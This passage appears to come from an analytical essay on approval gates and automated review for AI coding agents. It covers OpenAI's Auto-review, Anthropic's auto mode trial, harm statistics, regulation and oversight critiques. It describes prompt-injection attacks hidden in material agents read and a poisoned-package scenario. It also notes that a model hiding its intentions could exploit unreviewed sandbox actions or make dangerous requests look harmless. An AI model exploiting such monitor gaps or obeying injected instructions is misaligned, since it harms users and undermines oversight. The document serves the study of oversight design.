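OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex still works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate Codex agent reviews requests to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include commands that need extra access, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, and it doesn't give Codex any standing permissions.

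The reviewing agent sees more than Claude's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also run read-only checks. It could therefore learn about the 310 unpaid invoices, but it could also read an attacker's text, which auto mode is designed to avoid.

When Auto-review refuses an action, it gives the main agent a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes through Auto-review again, which can still refuse it.

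Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

We can't infer much about Auto-review's judgement from its 99% approval rate, just as we can't infer much about people's from their 97% rate. Its refusal of 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped is better evidence, though real cases may be harder to recognise. Auto-review also doesn't check routine actions inside the sandbox, so an agent may be able to delete the only copy of a file in a project folder without any review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions could exploit this gap, or make a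 dangerous request look harmless.

### The automatic half of the trial

In the trial where 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), while the testers refused 143 (13.6%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
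|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the reviewers or the automatic check had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the check alone, but 76 points more than the reviewers alone.

The testers did especially badly on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing six of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the other 937 (15%). Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked less dangerous to people. This overlap makes a second reviewer less useful than one that makes different mistakes from the first.

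A better human gate might contribute much more. The refusal rate with the best of Hossain and colleagues' interfaces was 75.8%. If people had refused the 116 commands at that rate, the combined total would have been about 1,025, or 97%. This estimate is optimistic, because the requests in that experiment were different and these 116 may be unusually hard. People would also have to read all the harmless commands that the check allows in order to find them.

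The trial covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks suggests that auto mode is far more selective, but that rate comes from an earlier version.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from real work in May and June 2026, using those that its safety system had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

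Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged manual or automatic sessions. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would do slightly worse overall.

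Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People working on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious, may have preferred manual approval. But people may have used auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm. Broad allow rules also complicate the comparison, because they may have let some harmful commands in the manual sessions run without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside.

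If the grading model has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will rate some of the classifier's misses as harmless, which makes auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is consistent with the trial's result, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would more than halve the serious harm a given user suffers.

### Outside testers and a critic

Anthropic also had two outside companies attack auto mode. The check missed 12% of all attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. In tests Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

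The Trajectory Labs result provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09% of attempts on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in Full Access mode. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

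The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it stops hidden instructions. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second program before running the tests, and that second program steals the user's data.

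Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. Anthropic's check looks for commands that download and run unknown code, so it might catch some of these attacks, but programmers install new packages all the time. A person who saw the command would probably approve it too. Willison recommends running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would help whether a person or a model reviews the command.

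### What an automatic check can't decide

An automatic check looks for dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. An action can be safe and authorised and still produce something the user doesn't want. If the manager asks for a new price list and the agent drops the discounts for long-standing customers, the edit may not reach the classifier, because it changes a file in the project folder. People also know things they never typed into the conversation. The manager might remember that an auditor is coming on Monday and will need the old records.

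Users probably reject many plans for reasons like these, and they get fewer chances to raise them when auto mode discourages the agent from asking questions.

One reply is that people who click "Allow" without reading don't supply this judgement either. The trial supports this for single permission prompts. A user who behaves like the typical tester loses very little when a model takes over the approvals, and gains a check that catches most dangerous commands.

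The reply is weaker for plans, because people reject so many of them. It is also weaker for users who read their approval prompts. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The trial also couldn't show how often people notice an unwanted result, because the testers weren't working on their own projects.

If companies all replace their reviewers with the same automatic check, they also lose the variety in human decisions. Suppose a malicious package leads agents at 1,000 companies to propose the same dangerous command. If each company has a reviewer with a 13.6% chance of refusing, about 864 companies run the command, but about 136 refuse it, and some of those may warn the others. Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same automatic check, which misses 11% of dangerous commands. The check would block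 most such commands, but one that it misses could run at every company without anyone seeing a prompt.

On average, the check is still far better, with about 110 companies harmed per command instead of 864. Its answers would vary somewhat between companies, because their settings and conversations differ. But an attacker can try different commands on their own copy of the product until one gets through. Developers can fix a shared weakness for everyone at once if somebody notices it.

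The agent and the check may also share weaknesses. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so if the agent also uses Sonnet 5, the same model may be checking its own proposals.

### Leaving some decisions to people

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three companies that use auto mode divide the work. Anthropic published these accounts and presumably chose satisfied customers, so they show which arrangements are possible but not how well they usually work.

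Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he approves each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself.

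Kunsman's method depends on the user remembering to switch. A rule that always requires approval for certain actions avoids this problem, but it has gaps if it works by matching a command's text. In Anthropic's example, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same operation written as `git -C <dir> push`. It is more dependable to give each serious action its own tool and attach the rule to that tool.

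For the clean-up of customer records, the division could look like this:

| Decision | Who or what decides | How the harness enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| What "old" means and which customers to delete | The manager | A plan gate |
| Running scripts on a copy of the database | The automatic check | Auto mode |
| Deleting 4,200 customers from the live database | The manager | A rule that always asks before the delete tool runs |
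| Emailing the sales team | The manager | A rule that always asks before the email tool runs |
| Changing the invoice table | Nobody; the agent can't do it | A database login without that permission |

If all goes well, the manager makes three decisions, compared with 60 if every tool call needed approval.

However, Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier, so the manager's answer replaces the automatic check instead of adding to it. If the manager reads prompts no better than the testers did, a rule meant to protect the live database could replace a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands with one that catches 13.6%. The rule makes sense if the prompt shows the 310 unpaid invoices and the manager takes the time to read it. A developer who wants both reviews can attach a hook that runs a separate check before the prompt appears.

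## Whether people will use agents that ask first

Leaving three decisions to the manager protects the customer records only while the manager keeps the approval gates on. If an agent that stops for approval gets noticeably less done than one that doesn't, people may turn the gates off or choose another product.

### The economic argument against waiting

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools of the kind Karnofsky proposed, which leave every action to people, will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are worth more because they can replace the people in the process. They will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather and what to try next learns more than one that can't.

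The second reason is a weak argument against an approval gate. An agent behind a gate still chooses its own searches and tests, and its developer can let it practise without approval prompts in a simulated environment. The economic reason matters more here because the gate mainly slows work down.

That reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one step of a process gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time, so further improvements to that step help less. Gwern's example is a trading firm in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the software becomes, the firm can't trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

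If an agent works for *A* minutes on a task and a person spends *H* minutes approving its actions, removing the approvals makes the task (*A* + *H*) / *A* times as fast. With 60 minutes of work and 55 of approval, that is 1.9 times. If a later agent does the same work in 6 minutes but still needs 55 minutes of approval, it is about ten times. The temptation to drop the gate therefore grows as agents speed up, even if reviewers get no slower.

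Gwern adds that people can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, and later they picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

An approver has fewer chances to do damage than a chess player, because the approver can only block a move. If the manager wrongly approves a deletion, the result is the same as with no gate. A wrong refusal usually causes some delay, though it could be serious if the agent was installing an urgent security fix.

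Trading is also an extreme case, since a delay of microseconds can lose the deal, whereas the manager's customers won't notice whether the clean-up finishes at three o'clock or four. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate that pressure by simulating the economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In the first, AI only assists people. In the second, agents can replace workers and copy themselves. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average, and the one without them did better in only about 2% of simulations. But Sytsma assumed that the human population limits growth in the first scenario and that developers have solved the safety problems in the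 second, so the comparison leaves out the errors a gate is meant to catch. Neither scenario covers a company whose agents do most of the work but ask before deleting a database.

### How people treat the prompts they have

Anthropic's figures from mid-2026 show that many users don't want to approve every command. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed all shell commands. Overall, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with approval prompts bypassed.

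These figures cover different degrees of rejection. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command counts towards the 62%, as does someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who start many sessions count more. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where bypassing prompts is much less risky.

The evidence also concerns prompts for single commands. Users of the same product often turn on plan mode themselves, which adds an approval gate, and they reject many of the plans they see. The evidence supports Gwern's claim when interruptions are frequent, but it doesn't show that people always refuse to wait.

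Anthropic also reports that among organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. This suggests that waiting for approval is expensive. But auto mode was still optional, and the people who adopted it may differ from those who didn't:

- They may have been more productive already, or more enthusiastic about agents.
- Their projects may have good automatic tests, which make long unattended runs practical.
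- Their employers may have improved other things at the same time. At Garner Health, which switched auto mode on for all 550 employees, engineers also built standard workflows for their agents.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they switched. The number of pull requests also measures output imperfectly, since a developer can split one change into three, and some changes create work for whoever has to repair them. A better test would assign developers to the two modes at random and count the changes still in use some months later.

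Even if auto mode caused the whole 25% increase in changes shipped, each change would take 80% as long as before, so waiting and approving would have taken up only a fifth of the time. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If interruptions had been the main obstacle, output should have risen by far more than 25%. The two figures cover different groups of users, but they suggest that other steps, such as deciding what to build and reviewing finished code, now take most of the time. Amdahl's law therefore limits the benefit of removing a gate, just as it limits the benefit of a faster agent.

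Auto mode also includes a check. Gusto adopted it because frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing permissions. At Nuro, engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered letting them skip permissions too dangerous for security and legal reasons. These companies wanted to stop waiting for a person but were still willing to have something block dangerous actions.

### The cost of careful review

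In Hossain and colleagues' invoice experiment, the median decision took 33.2 seconds with the most effective interface. At that pace, answering 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes, and answering ten would take less than six. The real total could be higher, because a few difficult decisions can raise the average well above the median.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) counts an unnecessary check-in as two seconds of a developer's time, so 100 prompts would take little more than three minutes. Two seconds is long enough to click a button but not to compare a list of customers with the user's instructions, so a designer who budgets two seconds per prompt is planning for users to respond without reading.

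Neither figure includes the time an agent spends waiting for someone to see the prompt. One of Nuro's agents ran from 10 pm to 5 am and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped for approval at 10:30 pm and the engineer had seen the prompt at 7 am, a half-minute decision would have delayed the work by eight and a half hours. A gate on an unattended run therefore causes much less delay if it comes before the person leaves or after the work is finished.

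Whether the review is worth its cost depends on what it prevents. Extending the earlier formula from one action to a whole task gives

net benefit = *p* × *d* × *L* − *n* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the task contains a serious error, *n* is the number of prompts and *c* is the cost of answering one. As before, *d* is the chance of catching the error and *L* is the loss. The next table uses *d* = 0.758, from the same interface, and a rate of £60 an hour for the reviewer's time, so each prompt costs about 55p. The other inputs are invented.

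| Chance of a serious error | Loss if it happens | Expected loss averted | Net benefit with 100 prompts | Net benefit with 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £20,000 | £303 | £248 | £298 |
| 2% | £500 | £8 | −£48 | £2 |
| 0.1% | £20,000 | £15 | −£40 | £10 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £0.38 | −£55 | −£5 |

If the agent improves until only one task in 1,000 contains a serious error, asking 100 times is no longer worthwhile, even when £20,000 is at stake. Asking ten times remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about one task in 2,700. Gwern is right that a better agent makes each approval less valuable, but a designer can respond by asking less often.

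The table assumes that the ten prompts include the dangerous action. If they include it only half the time, the benefit in the first row falls from £298 to £146, and 100 prompts become the better choice, as long as the reviewer reads the last prompt as carefully as the first. The calculation also leaves out wrong refusals. At the rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer would refuse about 14 of 100 harmless actions, and the agent would need to find another way or ask again.

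The person who spends time approving an agent's actions may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. If a manager answers the prompts and the agent sends customers each other's invoices, the customers lose their privacy. A user who considers only their own time will therefore switch off some gates that are worth keeping when the harm to others is counted. This is one reason for laws and company rules about human approval.

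### Users who want to be asked

Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. This fits the preference for intermediate checks that Zhou and colleagues found in their experiment.

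They also had reasons besides preventing disasters. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. A pause at a milestone can help developers keep that understanding even if they approve everything, because it gives them a chance to follow the work.

With only 21 people, the true share who prefer milestones could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 74%. People may also ask for check-ins in a survey and then skip them when a deadline is close. Still, the result shows that some experienced users see value in waiting at certain points, so a product that offers only constant prompts or no prompts at all will suit them badly.

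Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that tries to learn when each developer wants to be asked. It estimates this from features such as the size of a change and the developer's past approvals and refusals. In a small test with 11 file changes, they compared Hedwig with Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions. For a simulated cautious developer, another model judged that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about only two. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still asked four times.

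Learning from approvals is risky because a high approval rate can mean either that users trust the agent or that they have stopped reading the prompts. In setting up the test, Shukla and colleagues had Hedwig infer a preference for fewer check-ins from an approval rate of 90% or more. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the typical user would pass that threshold.

Another way to make a gate tolerable is to let the agent finish before anyone has to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed fewer responses from the user. On 11 other tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes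 in the other three. These results are evidence against the premise that an agent behind a gate must wait for approval before it continues. But the method works only for changes the computer can hold back, so it can't recall a password the agent has already sent to someone else.

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied the operator of a healthcare business where agents wrote the software and did much of the review. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she approved the approach to each new feature, tried the result on a private copy of the system, and had to approve every change before it went live. The agents couldn't reach the live data. She could keep up with the approvals because she didn't try to inspect every line of code.

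Her gate had limits too. She could judge a page by using it, but she relied on automatic monitors to check the backups, and some of these only checked that certain steps had happened. This is a single case, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the arrangement reduced defects. But it shows that someone who depends heavily on agents may still find a few approvals worth the delay.

### Utah's staged approval

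The law usually lets only licensed professionals make medical decisions such as prescribing, so an AI company can't remove the doctor's approval just because patients want faster service. In October 2026, Utah made an exception for the company Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first stage is an approval gate, because later prescriptions go out without a physician's prior approval.

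The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a 12-month agreement with the company. It relaxes certain rules for this service and states that it isn't an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under the laws it leaves in place.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Patients pay $4 per renewal. If a physician earns $200 an hour and needs three minutes per check, checking every renewal would cost $10 each, while checking one in ten would cost an average of $1 per renewal. With these invented labour costs, the service can make money only once physicians no longer have to check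 every renewal, which is Gwern's argument on a small scale.

The early stages provide some evidence before the checks loosen, but not much. If a physician finds no serious errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 250 cases without a serious error, it could be as high as about 1.2%, so rare side effects could easily go undetected in both stages.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. It also reports the state's reply that it had safeguards and that the incidents reported so far posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. A profession can thus defend a gate long after the market would have dropped it. The board may want to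 protect doctors' work as well as patients, but its members also know how a careless renewal can harm a patient.

Under professional rules, the person must not only be present but also hold a licence, which they can lose. A licence shows that a physician is able to judge a prescription, but they may still read the hundredth one less closely than the first.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

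The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

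None of this generally requires a person to approve an action before it happens. A system could comply by having a stop button and a way to reverse its decisions, if these suit the risk. The article's only explicit approval gate is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

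The obligations don't apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendment, the amendment moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review. An agent that tidies a small company's customer records would probably fall outside both.

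The word "effectively" sets a higher standard than having a person present. But most of the article concerns what the system must make possible, and a developer can provide a good display and a stop button to a company whose reviewers have ten seconds per case. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students in Vance and colleagues' experiment refused fewer forbidden apps over time even though they knew the rules.

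### Ben Green's critique and the replies to it

A law that requires human oversight may do harm if people can't perform that oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the operator.

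Working conditions are part of the problem. Green, commenting on how companies review decisions to ban email accounts, noted that the reviewers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

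Reviewers do sometimes catch errors, and Green himself cites a study in which staff did so. Better design can also help. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved less than half as many harmful requests with the best interface as with the most basic one. Green's evidence also comes from government algorithms, where reviewers judge people's cases, and some approvals are easier than that.

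Abolishing a weak requirement might also leave nothing in its place. A poor reviewer who stops one dangerous action in seven still helps, but only if the agency doesn't use the reviewer to justify deploying a system it would otherwise have rejected, which is what Green fears.

Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any human oversight they rely on works, rather than simply remove the people. The public would then review the decision. For an approval gate, the evidence could be the share of planted dangers that reviewers refuse under a normal workload. This would be harder to satisfy than a rule that somebody must click "Allow", and institutions could no longer use a gate that failed the test as an excuse.

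### Employers and insurers

An employer can demand such evidence without waiting for a law, and can stop users from switching gates off. Claude Code lets administrators set the permission mode for a whole organisation, and engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings. Such rules keep a gate in place when an employee is in a hurry, but employees may approve without reading if the employer's output targets leave them no time to read.

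Chad Kunsman checks each tool call himself when he works on Gusto's live systems. He told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That responsibility gives him a reason to look carefully, but he also needs the time and information to judge what he approves.

An insurer could have a similar influence by refusing to pay for damage from an action that nobody approved. The simplest requirement would be a log with a name beside every deletion, but that shows only that someone was present. An insurer trying to reduce its losses would learn more from the results of planted tests, the number of prompts each reviewer handles and proof that the backups can be restored. It could then charge less for a gate that catches dangerous actions, which would give the company a financial reason to accept the delay.
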